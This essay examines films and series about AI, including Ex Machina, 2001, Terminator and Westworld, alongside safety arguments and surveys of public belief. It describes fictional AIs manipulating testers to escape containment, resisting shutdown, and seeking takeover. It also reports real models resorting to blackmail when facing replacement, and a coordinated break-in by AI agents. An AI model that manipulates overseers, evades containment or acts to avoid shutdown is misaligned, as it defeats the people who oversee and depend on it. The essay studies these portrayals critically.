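Watts offers an explanation for these facts. He usually complains that fiction gives any self-aware machine a survival instinct for no reason, but he thinks Garland avoids this mistake because Nathan built in the wish to live and be free as the goal of the test. The New Atlantis explains Jade's behaviour in the same way. Nathan supports this reading when he calls Ava "a rat in a maze" and says he gave her one way out. On this reading, Ava wants to escape because Nathan made her want to, and he then counted manipulation as success. This is a different safety problem from the instrumental one, and it reflects worse on Nathan because he trained his machine to do what his locks are meant to prevent.

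The other difficulty is that White mostly asks why Ava leaves after Nathan is dead. By then nobody is about to erase her, so the threat of erasure explains why she had to get free of Nathan but not why she had to get on the helicopter. Staying is risky because the pilot is due at eight in the morning to collect Caleb, and there would be two bodies and a prisoner in the house. Leaving is also risky, and Watts names a problem that White missed, that Ava needs somewhere to charge. Garland answered on Reddit that he had imagined a near future in which charging plates were common. Watts replies that Caleb should then have known what they were.

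Which choice is rational depends on what Ava wants. White assumes that she wants safety and power. But in the third session she tells Caleb that, if she could go anywhere, she would go to a busy traffic intersection, because it would give her "a concentrated but shifting view of human life", and in the last scene she stands at one. If she meant it, running a company from a bunker would be a poor way to get that view. Her wish could be human curiosity or the interest of a machine that Nathan built out of recordings of people. But if she is sincere when she asks Nathan whether it is strange "to have made something that hates you", her motives can't be purely instrumental.

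White's alternative is a machine that stays hidden, takes over a dead man's identity and builds up influence through his company. Such a machine would follow the instrumental logic about resources more closely than Ava does, and it would be far more dangerous. If White is right about what a clever machine would do, *Ex Machina* understates the danger.

### HAL, Skynet and the Entity

People attribute at least two motives to HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). The astronauts Bowman and Poole think that HAL has made an error, and they shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting him. HAL reads their lips. He kills Poole, cuts off life support to the hibernating crew, and tells Bowman, "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it". That motive is instrumental, since HAL resists disconnection to protect the mission.

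The film's director, Stanley Kubrick, explained HAL's behaviour in more human terms. The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in "2001"?* quotes a 1969 interview in which he said that HAL had "an acute emotional crisis" because he couldn't accept evidence that he was fallible. A picture caption in Dennett and Stork (2020), *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, similarly likens HAL to "a neurotic who could not observe his own symptoms".

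A third explanation, from Arthur C. Clarke's novel and the sequel *2010*, is that HAL was given conflicting instructions. His makers designed him to report information accurately, and the authorities on Earth then told him to hide the purpose of the mission from the crew. If the crew are dead, he can obey both instructions because he no longer has to lie to anyone. This explanation doesn't require HAL to feel pride or fear, and neither instruction sounds dangerous on its own. An AISafety.info article on misalignment in fiction identifies the same kind of conflict in Isaac Asimov's story "Liar!", in which a robot will hurt someone whether it tells the truth or keeps silent, and Asimov's First Law forbids both. Asimov's stories are about how his laws fail, which people who cite the laws as a safety measure tend to forget.

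Characters in the *Terminator* films explain Skynet's war on people as self-defense rather than hatred, as skluug shows by quoting their dialogue. In the first film, Skynet "saw all people as a threat". In the second, its operators panic when it becomes self-aware and try to pull the plug, and "Skynet fights back". Critics who think Skynet hates people may be confusing it with Agent Smith, the machine in *The Matrix* who despises humanity. Piper's complaint about deep loathing therefore doesn't apply to Skynet.

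But skluug is a little too quick to call Skynet's motive instrumental, because the films never give Skynet a goal that survival would serve. A viewer could plausibly suppose that the military told it to defend the country against all threats, and that it came to count the people trying to shut it down among them. Without such a goal, Skynet simply wants to live, as an animal does, which is the assumption Watts usually objects to. The films also tie the disaster to the moment Skynet becomes self-aware, so a viewer can get the motive roughly right but wrongly conclude that self-awareness is the warning sign.

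The post concedes that time travel is absurd and that the war is too even, because Skynet never does anything especially clever. According to skluug, this last fault means the real risk would be "worse than Terminator". AISafety.info adds that a machine trying to kill people would have little reason to build human-shaped soldiers, but it credits the films with showing how competition makes Skynet hard to avoid.

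The Entity, the villain of the last two *Mission: Impossible* films, spreads through computer networks, fakes voices and images, and relies on a human follower rather than a robot army for physical work. Its methods are the most realistic of the three. AISafety.info places it among the AIs whose makers gave them a harmless-sounding task, and notes that when a fictional AI tries to take over the world, the takeover is usually a means to some other end. In the films, governments are hunting for a key that would let them control or destroy the Entity, and it tries to stop them. Its motive is about as instrumental as Skynet's, and the audience likewise learns much more about what it fears than about its purpose.

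*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019), which covers fictional failures alongside other kinds, notes that most shows about AI failure follow Skynet's pattern of a self-aware AI that tries to destroy humanity. The exceptions it mentions often illustrate misalignment better. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, for instance, a computer pursues a goal most people would approve of, ending conflict, by imprisoning humanity.

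### Westworld's control failures

The hosts in *Westworld* almost always have human motives, so the series is a poor guide to why a machine might turn on its owners. It is a better guide to how an organisation loses control of its machines. Conn (2016) identifies three weaknesses in the park in *Westworld Op-Ed*, an article for the Future of Life Institute. One man can change the hosts' programs without anyone else checking that the changes are safe, the hosts show signs of remembering how guests treated them, and, according to one character, a single line of code keeps them from harming people.

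Conn asked Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, what would happen if the nightly wipe of the hosts' memories were incomplete. Riedl thinks of the hosts as reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from positive and negative rewards. For such an agent, being shot would be more like losing points in a computer game than like feeling pain. After a complete wipe, it will be as though nothing happened, but if traces survive, the hosts can learn which people and situations make them lose points and plan ahead to avoid them, for example by "acting in advance to stop humans from harming them".

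So cruelty could make a machine dangerous without making it resentful, but only if the machine keeps learning while it is in use, its designers have set it up so that harm from guests counts against it, and some of what it learns survives the wipe. The grief and self-discovery that return with Dolores's memories belong to the plot. So does the series' theory of consciousness, in which she awakens by coming to recognise an inner voice as her own. The philosopher David Chalmers told Conn that the theory was "hopeless", even for robots, though he had no doubt that the hosts as the series presents them are sentient.

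Ford's update gives the hosts small gestures drawn from old memories. This makes them more lifelike, but it also makes some of them malfunction, which the staff don't foresee. The finale shows that Ford meant the hosts to wake up, so a software change that the staff hadn't fully tested was also sabotage on his part. A second person with the power to refuse the update, which the park lacked, would have helped against both untested effects and sabotage.

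The staff also misread or ignore the signs. In the first episode they retire the host who plays Dolores's father because he is malfunctioning, and then question Dolores. She tells them that she has never lied to them and would never hurt a living thing. They send her back to her loop, where she kills a fly on her neck, though earlier in the episode the hosts had not reacted to flies crawling over their faces. The staff had asked a machine whether it was safe and taken its word, which is roughly how Caleb tests Ava. The two technicians who find Maeve awake don't report it because they are afraid of getting into trouble.

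The least realistic part of the park is how well its engineers understand their machines. Maeve's intelligence is a setting on a tablet, and Chalmers wondered whether anything so complex and brain-like would be that easy to control. Near the end of the first season, a tablet displays her rebellion as a step-by-step script that somebody wrote for her. That would make her another captive whose wish to escape came from a programmer, though she gets off the train at the last moment, seemingly by her own choice. People who could read a machine's mind on a tablet would have much less trouble spotting a dangerous machine.

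### The films as seen in 2026

In 2026 journalists began to describe these films as realistic. The South China Morning Post (2026) published an Associated Press list of eight films, saying they "strikingly foretell" the consequences of AI. The first entry quotes James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*: "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen." In September Qazinform's *CineCrossroads* recommended *Terminator 2* because its warning about handing critical decisions to machines "feels more relevant than ever".

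The most thoughtful version came the same month on American public radio, in a week of public warnings from insiders at AI companies. In Nadworny, Brumfiel and Detrow (2026), *Cineplexity*, the science correspondent Geoff Brumfiel chose *Ex Machina* as the film that scares him most. He had just rewatched the ending and realised that the audience has no idea what Ava has been thinking the whole time. It reminded him of a recent attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which about 1,200 AI agents coordinated a break-in and sent each other "zany", weird messages. Nobody had told them to break in, but they did so to carry out their task.

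Brumfiel's comparison is a good one because it holds even though the attack looked almost nothing like the film. In both, people gave a system a goal and didn't foresee how it would pursue it. But the attack had no robot, face or prisoner, and it involved more than a thousand machines instead of one. His colleague Scott Detrow was thinking of *The Terminator* and of AI taking over drones in the war in Ukraine, but he doubted that AI was anywhere close to seizing nuclear silos. Brumfiel wasn't sure that the world was heading for a *Terminator* scenario either.

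A sceptic can reply that lists of prophetic films include the guesses that came true and leave out the misses. If a hundred films each made ten guesses about future machines, and each guess had a one in ten chance of coming true, about a hundred would come true by luck, which is plenty for a list of eight films. Brumfiel himself has been annoyed since 1999 by the premise of *The Matrix*, in which machines farm human bodies for energy, because it "thermodynamically makes no sense". Frightening stories are also less dominant than people remember. *De HAL 9000 y Robotina a Terminator y M3GAN*, in the Uruguayan newspaper El País, reports that Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University built a database of a century of AI in films and found that fewer than a third of the portrayals imagined a dystopian future. A sceptic could draw up an equally impressive list of films that foretold helpful, talkative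 machines.

This reply is fair to the press lists but weaker against skluug, whose case rests on the two premises and doesn't depend on any film having come true. It is also weak against the reading of Ava's test, since *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* identifies the risks of tricked gatekeepers and unforeseen channels by analysing containment. Still, the match between the film and the research is unsurprising, because Garland had read Shanahan before he wrote the script. An idea he took from researchers doesn't become better supported because an actor performs it well. Better evidence comes from tests on real models, some of which have resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement.

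AISafety.info is sympathetic to the comparisons but advises people to use films as illustrations rather than arguments. One reason is that some very dangerous kinds of misalignment would make dull films, as would the sudden extinction Bostrom describes.

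## The view that the stories are about people and should not be read as forecasts

Some literary scholars and critics think the robots in these stories stand for people, such as workers, women or the subjects of a dictatorship. In their view, a viewer who asks whether Ava's escape is realistic has misunderstood what kind of story it is, and films should not be judged by how well they describe machines. Yudkowsky and skluug both judge them that way. Yudkowsky complains that films misrepresent machines, and skluug replies that they are accurate about the danger.

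### Heffernan and Hermann on literal reading

Teresa Heffernan's *Orga is not Mecha* (2023) traces the fear of superintelligence to fiction that scientists took literally. Heffernan, an English professor at Saint Mary's University in Canada, starts with Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. Butler's 1872 novel is a satire whose characters destroy every invention of the previous 271 years because they fear that machines will evolve and take over. Some readers thought Butler was mocking Darwin, but he answered in a preface that he had been illustrating a "specious misuse of analogy", in this case between machines and living things.

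Turing's wartime colleague Irving John Good wrote in 1966 that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. He added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. Stanley Kubrick consulted Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky while making *2001*, and later said that most leading computer theorists expected very intelligent machines to develop love, hate and fear. HAL became a goal for engineers, who were still asking in 2018 whether they could build his equal. In Heffernan's view, scientists and film-makers inspire each other, and fiction often takes the place of proof.

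Heffernan follows the critic Frank Kermode in defining a myth as a fiction that people no longer recognise as fiction. She thinks the story of evolving machines has become a myth that serves the AI industry. In May 2023 the heads of several AI companies and researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton signed a warning that AI might cause human extinction. Heffernan thinks those who sincerely believe this are displacing another worry onto rogue machines, because they can't admit the damage their industry does to society and the climate.

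Heffernan's title comes from Spielberg's film *A.I.*, in which "mecha" are machines and "orga" are living things. The robot boy David hears his owner read *Pinocchio*, insists that stories are real, and sets off to find the Blue Fairy who will make him human. Heffernan compares the AI industry to David because, in her view, neither can tell fiction from fact.

Heffernan's history is useful, but Turing gave his own reasons before he mentioned Butler: the machines wouldn't die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Anyone who rejects his conclusion has to answer those reasons, whatever Butler meant. The complaint that fiction stands in for evidence has also weakened since 2023, because some real models have resorted to blackmail in tests. As for displacement, Heffernan offers no evidence about any particular person's unconscious motives, and a fear that distracts someone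 from another problem may still be justified.

Heffernan is more convincing about what literal readers miss. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", is about decisions that people make. An engineer who wants the cheapest labour reduces the human being to whatever is useful for work. The factory's owners grow rich, workers lose their jobs and governments use the robots as soldiers. The play is easy to group with *The Terminator* because it ends with the robots destroying humanity. But Heffernan's reading also implies a warning about the future, in which the danger comes from employers and governments instead of machines. That warning needs evidence from outside the play as much as Turing's does.

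Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies science fiction, accepts both readings. Hermann (2024), in *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*, says that Skynet and the machine ruler of *The Matrix* express a real fear of technology outrunning human control and are also metaphors for oppressive systems that nobody can resist. For example, a 2020 television version of *Brave New World* replaced Aldous Huxley's human rulers with an AI named Indra. Hermann expects that a new film of Franz Kafka's *The Trial* would also use an AI to replace the court that prosecutes Josef K. without telling him why. *Fictionalizing the Robot and Artificial Intelligence*, by contrast, argues that a film about household robot slaves doesn't make anyone think about future robots, because the robots represent underprivileged humans. That claim is too strong, since one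 viewer can think about both.

Hermann's Kafka example suggests a rough test of replacing the machine with a person or an institution and seeing how much of the plot still works. *The Trial* would not change, because its officials are already human. Most of *Ex Machina* would still work, since a captive woman could also charm a visitor into helping her escape from a rich man's house. But she couldn't cut the power with her charging plates, and nobody would invite a stranger to judge whether she was conscious. These parts of the plot require a machine, so the film is largely but not entirely about people.

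### Ava as a woman

In 2015 an article in The Conversation called the AI in *Ex Machina* incidental and described the film as a male fantasy about a perfect, subservient sex robot. It compared the film with *The Stepford Wives*, in which the men of a town have their wives turned into obedient automata. On this reading, the drama comes from men's fear of a woman who fights back. According to a New Statesman profile of Garland, Nathan fantasizes about being a creator-god, and Caleb about being the knight who rescues the prisoner. Caleb spends a week asking whether Ava has a mind, but spends much less time wondering what she might be thinking.

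Critics disagree about whether the film exposes these fantasies or indulges them. Los Angeles Review of Books' *Feminus Ex Machina* complains that female AIs on screen are perfected bodies, while intelligence belongs to disembodied computers like HAL. The Take's *Is “Ex Machina” Sexist?* lists the film's stereotypes, including Kyoko as the silent Asian sex toy and Ava as the temptress who can escape only by flirting. The New Statesman's writer objected that Garland had to objectify Ava in order to criticise objectification, since the women appear naked and the men do not. Garland answered that he wanted to show the inequality, and that adding naked men would have undermined the point. He has also said that he sees Ava as resourceful rather than duplicitous, and that he is on her side when she escapes. Ava does outthink both men, though partly by using the body that Nathan designed to attract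 Caleb.

If Ava stands for a captive woman, the film isn't wrong about machines when it gives her a longing for freedom, and White's complaint that Nathan has built an artificial human misses the point. The AI still matters on this reading. A critic of male fantasy and a safety researcher can both object to Nathan's rigged test, because a man's wishes make him a poor judge of a machine built to please him. Similar wishes shape real products. Deborah Cameron, a linguist at Oxford, told the New Statesman that most people prefer a female satnav, and that when they ask for an "approachable" voice they mean a subservient one.

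### Garland on surveillance and rights

In Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots*, an interview he gave when the film opened in America in 2015, Garland himself said he suspected that the wave of AI films had "nothing to do with AIs" and came from anxiety about surveillance. His plot fits this, since Nathan trains Ava on data from hacked phones and watches his guest by camera. One person involved in financing the film doubted that audiences would believe a phone could gather so much about its owner, but had no such doubts about a walking, talking robot. During production, Edward Snowden's revelations showed that real surveillance was more extensive than Garland had imagined.

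The interviewer suggested that the film shows we won't be able to control AIs. Garland said he thought we shouldn't try to, because sentient machines would have rights. A group of AI scientists had met in Puerto Rico that January and signed a letter about ensuring that AI does what people want. Garland accepted that goal only for machines that are not self-aware.

Someone who watches *Ex Machina* as a warning about AI risk sees Ava's escape as a disaster that better locks would have prevented. Garland thinks Nathan had no right to lock her up. But rights don't rule out all control. Courts imprison dangerous people and doctors quarantine patients without denying that those people can suffer. If Ava is sentient, she has a claim not to be erased, but Caleb still has a claim not to be left to die behind a locked door. Garland himself called it a fact that AIs are potentially dangerous and compared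 them with nuclear power, which he rather likes.

Garland also said that a sentient AI is "not going to be like a human". This is close to Yudkowsky's position but hard to reconcile with Ava, who looks and talks like a human and seems to have human-like motives. His remark about surveillance doesn't fully fit the film's history either. He says he got the idea while reading about machine consciousness so that he could argue with a friend who thought machines could never be sentient. He asked scientists to check the script, and when one pointed out that Caleb's task wasn't a proper Turing test, he added a speech explaining the difference. He evidently cared about getting the machines right as well as the surveillance.

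### Westworld and the bicameral mind

The writers of *Westworld* took a theory about ancient people and applied it to robots. In a 1976 bestseller, the psychologist Julian Jaynes proposed that humans became conscious only about 3,000 years ago. Before then, he argued, one half of the brain issued commands, and the other half took them for the voices of gods and obeyed. *Why the Bicameral Mind Theory Is Crucial to Unlocking 'Westworld'* (Patches, 2016) outlines this two-chambered arrangement, the "bicameral mind". Jaynes's main evidence was that characters in Homer's *Iliad* never look inward, whereas those in the *Odyssey* reflect and make their own decisions. He was drawing conclusions about real minds from characters in poems, a habit Heffernan criticises in Turing, but a poet may leave out his heroes' private thoughts for reasons of style.

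In *Westworld*, Ford's dead partner Arnold pictured a mind as a pyramid, with memory at the bottom, then improvisation, then self-interest, and at the top something he never reached. Dahl (2016), in *The Trippy Theory of Consciousness at the Heart of Westworld*, quotes Ford explaining that Arnold made the hosts hear their programming as an inner guide, hoping that "in time, their own voice would take over". Dolores finally recognises that a voice she had taken for Arnold's is her own. According to TheWrap's *‘Westworld’: Meaning Behind Finale Title ‘The Bicameral Mind’*, she becomes fully conscious at this moment.

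Chalmers called the theory hopeless even for robots because, he told Conn, anyone who wanted a robot to know its own thoughts could more easily program it to monitor them directly. He also suspected that the writers were really describing self-consciousness. This is a serious problem for the plot, because a host who hears a voice and mistakes it for a god's is already having an experience, so learning whose voice it is can't be what makes experience begin.

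The theory works better as a story about people who throw off a master or come to terms with their past. The New Republic takes the series to suggest that being human means being traumatised by life, since memories of torture and death raise the hosts above servitude. Favard, in *The maze wasn't made for you*, observes that painful pasts also make characters more engaging to an audience, and that Ford and Arnold are storytellers as well as engineers. When Ford's colleague Bernard discovers that he is a host and that the son he mourns never existed, Ford tells him that his imagined suffering makes him lifelike. Bernard replies that pain exists only in the mind, and asks how his differs from Ford's. Ford answers that there is no threshold at which anyone, host or human, becomes fully alive.

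### Cruelty to machines that may feel nothing

If hosts like Bernard feel real pain, the guests who torture them are doing something terrible. In *It's Westworld. What's Wrong With Cruelty to Robots?* (2018), the psychologist Paul Bloom and the neuroscientist Sam Harris argue that harming a conscious machine is wrong to the degree that it can suffer. They doubt that people could rightly use such machines even as servants programmed to enjoy the work. It is harder to judge cruelty to a host that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing.

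Bloom and Harris cite Immanuel Kant, who thought that animals had no moral value of their own but condemned cruelty to them because he believed it hardens a person towards other people. They expect torturing lifelike robots to have the same effect. They admit that the evidence for a similar effect from violent video games is weak, and that violent crime fell as games became more realistic. But they think a real Westworld would be more troubling, because harming a host would feel identical to harming a person.

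That isn't quite true of a guest who is sure that the hosts feel nothing, because a murderer has no such assurance about his victim. Skeptic magazine points out that Ford, in the series, protects his business by misleading guests about how sentient the hosts have become. Kant's argument also depends on a prediction about what the park does to its visitors. If they went home as gentle as they came, his argument would give no reason to object.

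BMJ's *Westworld, ethics and maltreating robots* (2020) raises a related difficulty. The philosopher John Danaher has argued that there is a case for banning the use of sex robots designed for fantasies of rape or child abuse, on the grounds that it harms the user's moral character. The guests could reply that murder and cruelty are immoral because they have victims, and that the park has none. Someone who says that pretending is wrong too must explain why, perhaps by arguing that taking pleasure in what looks like agony is a fault in itself, even if nobody suffers and the person never harms anyone else. This argument is unlikely to persuade the guests, but people who find it obvious won't need Kant's prediction.

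Uncertainty gives a better reason. A guest who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the hosts can feel is like a hunter who fires into a bush that has a one in ten chance of hiding a child. The hunter does wrong even if the bush is empty. The strength of this argument depends on the odds, on which experts disagree widely. Riedl told Conn that a robot's display of pain would be an illusion, useful for showing people its internal state in a way they grasp at once. Chalmers, who had no doubt that the hosts are sentient, asked what they lack that could excuse how the guests treat them. They have no lasting memory or free will, but nobody thinks severe amnesia makes it acceptable to rape or kill a person.

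### Faces and feelings

Bloom and Harris say that if you watch the hosts suffer, you already know "in your heart and your gut" that their suffering would matter. But viewers are watching Evan Rachel Wood, a human actor, pretend to be in pain. Their sympathy shows how people respond to a human face, but it can't show whether a machine with such a face would feel anything.

In a 2026 essay in Noema, Anil Seth traces such responses partly to people's habit of assuming that intelligence and feeling go together, which is especially strong with anything that uses language. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is rather similar to a chatbot inside, but Seth knows of nobody who thinks it is conscious. People respond to the programs' behaviour, which differs much more than their inner workings.

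Knowing this may not help. Seth thinks the impression that a machine is conscious could be as persistent as the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length still look unequal to someone who has measured them. The World Economic Forum's *The ethical issues we'll have to face as we learn to live* (2016) suggests that we might therefore have to treat violence towards lifelike robots as wrong even though the suffering is imaginary. Seth warns that if we care about machines that feel nothing, we may give them rights that prevent us from switching them off, but if we teach ourselves to ignore their apparent distress, we risk the hardening that Kant described.

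People can also make the opposite mistake and miss feeling in something that has no face. Seth worries more about cerebral organoids, brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, than about new language models. An organoid can't speak or look at anyone, so little about it would prompt sympathy if it did begin to feel. Seth acknowledges that humans have often denied moral standing to animals and other people. But with AI, he expects us to err more often by seeing feeling that isn't there, because chatbots use language as we do but aren't alive.

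That expectation rests partly on Seth's view that consciousness probably requires life, which he calls a minority position. Bloom and Harris think it more likely that the right software would be conscious on any hardware. If they are right, a program with no face or voice could suffer without anyone noticing. The hosts are an awkward case for both sides because their makers print them from organic flesh. Seth would have more reason to take their pain seriously than a chatbot's. But life in his sense involves cells that constantly maintain and rebuild themselves, and flesh that bleeds may not have them.

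### Audiences who read literally anyway

People who worry about the influence of films can reply that audiences will treat the stories as forecasts whatever their authors intend. Some of Heffernan's own evidence supports this reply. Butler explained his satire in a preface, but Heffernan says Turing still took it literally. The studio that released *2001* promised that everything in it could happen within three decades, although Kubrick preferred to leave the film open to interpretation. Heffernan also complains that an online search turns up scores of headlines about fiction coming true.

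*Westworld* was read the same way. Nautilus found Ford's idea of AI strikingly similar to that of Simon Stringer, who directs an Oxford centre for neuroscience and AI, and interviewed him about the series and the threat AI might pose. Some writers welcome this kind of reading. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) quotes the novelist Chen Qiufan, who thinks speculative stories can serve as warnings. It adds that science fiction helps make such scenarios plausible to people, though apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful AI.

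This doesn't make the literal reading correct, but it does mean that a critic can't undo a film's influence by explaining what the film is really about. A viewer who leaves *Ex Machina* expecting machines to lie to him has that expectation whether Garland was thinking of surveillance, women or robots. Only surveys and interviews can show how many viewers come away expecting this.

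## What surveys and interviews show about films and beliefs

Researchers have counted films about AI, polled thousands of people in America and Britain, and interviewed students and campaigners. They have found little evidence that people who watch more of these films are more likely to expect a robot uprising. But people do seem to draw on images from films when they talk about one.

### What is on screen

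Andrew Maynard's database, which El País reported on, lists 169 films from 1927 to 2026 in which AI is central to the plot, spanning 31 countries and 21 languages. In Future of Being Human's *AI movies may be less dystopian than we think*, Maynard says he wanted to know how dystopian the films really are after the AI company Anthropic blamed dystopian science fiction for teaching its models to act "evil".

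He built the collection with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and sorted each film into one of eight categories by the future it shows. Dystopian films, in which AI helps make the world substantially worse than it is today, make up 32%. Another 22% show the present with AI added, and 12% show life gradually improving. The dystopian share has fallen over time.

Maynard's 32% figure for dystopian films excludes films in which AI defeats, displaces or wipes out humanity. He puts those in a separate category, "supersession", and counts a film as dystopian only if people are still living in the ruined world. Measuring how often AI ends badly for people on screen therefore requires adding the two categories together.

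Maynard admits that the categories are subjective, that Claude was a "not-always-reliable research assistant", and that the work isn't yet good enough for a journal. He also counts every film once, so *Terminator 2* has the same weight as an independent film that hardly anyone saw. The count therefore describes what film-makers produce rather than what audiences watch. Surprisingly, American films were the least dystopian among the five countries or regions he compared. Japanese films were more dystopian, although the Royal Society had presented Japan as the home of friendly robots.

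*Ex Machina* has probably had more attention from critics than from the public. In April 2023, Morning Consult asked 2,201 American adults for their opinion of 25 films about AI (*National Tracking Poll #2304029*, 2023). For *Ex Machina*, 26% had a favourable opinion, 8% had an unfavourable one, and 66% didn't know or had no opinion. Some of the 66% may have heard of the film, so the poll doesn't show how many people know it, but only 39% gave that answer for *I, Robot*, a Will Smith film from 2004. Among adults under 35, 52% had no view of *Ex Machina*, compared with 83% of those aged 65 and over. If the film has shaped what most Americans think about AI, it has probably done so indirectly, through people who saw it and then wrote or talked about it.

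### What people picture when they hear "AI"

People often mention robots when surveys let them describe AI in their own words. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a spring 2020 survey of 1,222 Americans whose age, education and gender roughly matched the census. Asked for one word to describe AI, 36.7% of respondents named robots or androids. Another 20.4% named an existing technology, such as computers or speech recognition, and 11.0% named a future one, often by mentioning a character such as R2-D2 or HAL 9000.

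In March of the same year, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). About 29% mentioned robots and 11% mentioned science fiction. *The Terminator* and Skynet were the most common fictional answers, but only 35 people gave them.

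British respondents mentioned fiction even less often. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), in *Scary Robots*, surveyed 1,078 people and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 25% mentioned robots, but only 14 people, about 2%, mentioned fiction. The difference from the American figure may come from the question. People explaining AI to a friend need a definition, whereas people saying the first thing that comes to mind can give any association, and films supply associations more readily than definitions.

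From the answer "robot", we can learn how someone pictures AI, but not what they think about its inner workings or motives. Nader and colleagues' respondents had views on those subjects that didn't much resemble what films show. From a list of ten things AI might be able to do, about half chose replacing human jobs, and about half chose thinking logically. Only 19% chose taking over the world, and 7% chose feeling emotion, despite decades of films about robots with feelings. Some respondents may have been thinking only of the AI of 2020, since the question was about what AI can do, not what it might do one day.

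That makes another result from Nader and colleagues hard to interpret. They also asked whether the AI in particular films, series and games was realistic. For *Westworld*, 47.0% said it was realistic and 33.9% said it was unrealistic. The share who said it was realistic was 54.2% for *Her* and 35.1% for the *Terminator* films. The hosts in *Westworld* plainly have emotions, so many of the people who found them realistic must have meant something other than that AI can feel. They may have been thinking of the hosts' appearance or behaviour, of machines in the distant future, or of a company that loses control of its product.

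Before the survey, the researchers showed clips from *Terminator 2* and other films to small groups of students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin. Only one participant thought an AI doomsday was realistic. That person rejected the films' version and instead expected an AI that was very smart in one way and "extremely stupid in another" to burn the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. Even after seeing Skynet, this viewer could imagine a disaster that didn't require a machine to hate people or become self-aware.

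More people in Britain took the idea of powerful machines seriously. Cave and colleagues described eight possible effects of AI, four hopeful and four frightening, and asked people to rate each from 1 to 10. One, labelled "Uprising", was that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us. 44% had heard this idea before, 30% thought it likely and 16% thought it unlikely. It concerned 45% of people and excited 7%. But the wording describes only ability, not rebellion, so the 30% who thought it likely didn't necessarily believe that machines will resent us or that the plot of *The Terminator* will come true. Slightly more people, 51%, worried about relying too much on machines that replace humans in jobs and relationships.

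### Whether people who watch more science fiction think differently

The communication scholar George Gerbner and his colleagues developed cultivation theory in the 1970s. According to the theory, people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the world as television shows it. For example, it predicts that heavy viewers will overestimate how common violent crime is. Later researchers applied the theory to particular genres. Their version implies that people who watch a lot of science fiction will come to share its usual picture of AI.

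Surveys have mostly not found that films shape people's beliefs about AI. Nader and colleagues compared people who said they got information about AI from entertainment with people who didn't, and found no significant difference in how many believed AI could take over the world. Those who relied on entertainment were more likely to say AI could replace jobs, but so were those who relied on the news, to about the same degree. Most people used more than one source, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them.

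Brewer and colleagues asked people how often they watched science fiction and how far they supported developing AI, funding research on it or banning it. They surveyed 1,205 of the same people again about six months later. Regular viewers were more likely to mention a fictional AI when asked for their first thought about AI. But they were no more likely to describe AI as a danger or as a benefit, and viewing didn't predict support for AI in March or how that support changed by the autumn. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the effects of menacing and friendly machines on screen may cancel each other out. Cultivation theory depends on viewers absorbing a dominant picture, and Maynard's count suggests that AI films may not have one.

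Viewing did matter in combination with other habits. Among people who followed technology news closely, Brewer and colleagues' model predicted support of 2.89 on a scale from 0 to 4 for regular viewers of science fiction and 2.30 for people who rarely watched it. News about AI was mostly favourable at the time, so it may have led viewers to dismiss the frightening films as exaggerated. By contrast, among science fiction fans, predicted support fell from 2.65 for those who rarely talked about technology to 1.77 for those who talked about it nearly every day. One possible reason is that people talk more about murderous robots than helpful ones. These combinations explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in attitudes, so they shouldn't be given much weight.

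Some studies have found that people who watch more robot films are warmer towards machines. Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, gave 287 people a list of 12 robot films and a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots. People who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes, whether the robots in them were likeable or not. The correlation was −0.281, so the number of films seen accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes. Only three films, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, were individually linked to less negative attitudes. All three have likeable robots, and the effects were small. The researchers detected no such link for *The Terminator* or *2001*. They suggest that seeing robots on screen may work like meeting people from an unfamiliar group, which tends to reduce prejudice.

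A more recent survey had similar results. In February 2024, the firm Qualtrics asked 1,015 American adults about two technologies that don't exist, uploading a human mind to a computer and making other planets habitable. People who watched more science fiction were more likely to support mind uploading, even though the series *Black Mirror* has shown uploaded minds kept as servants and repeatedly electrocuted. People who felt more immersed in such stories were also more likely to expect someone to develop both technologies. A frightening story may still make a technology seem possible and exciting, though the survey didn't ask about AI in general.

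### People who find screen AI realistic

Whether people believe what science fiction shows may matter more than how much of it they watch. Nader and colleagues found that people who thought entertainment shows AI realistically were much more likely to say they could have an emotional relationship with an AI or feel affection for one. The researchers describe them as nearly four times more likely, but 4.0 is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if readers take it for a ratio of the two groups' percentages.

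Among people who found screen AI realistic, 153 said they could feel affection for an AI and 208 said they couldn't. Among those who found it unrealistic, 23 said they could and 126 said they couldn't. The share who could imagine such affection was therefore 42% in the first group and 15% in the second. The first share is a little under three times the second, which is a large difference. The odds, meaning the number who said yes divided by the number who said no, were about 0.74 and 0.18, so they were roughly four times as high in the first group.

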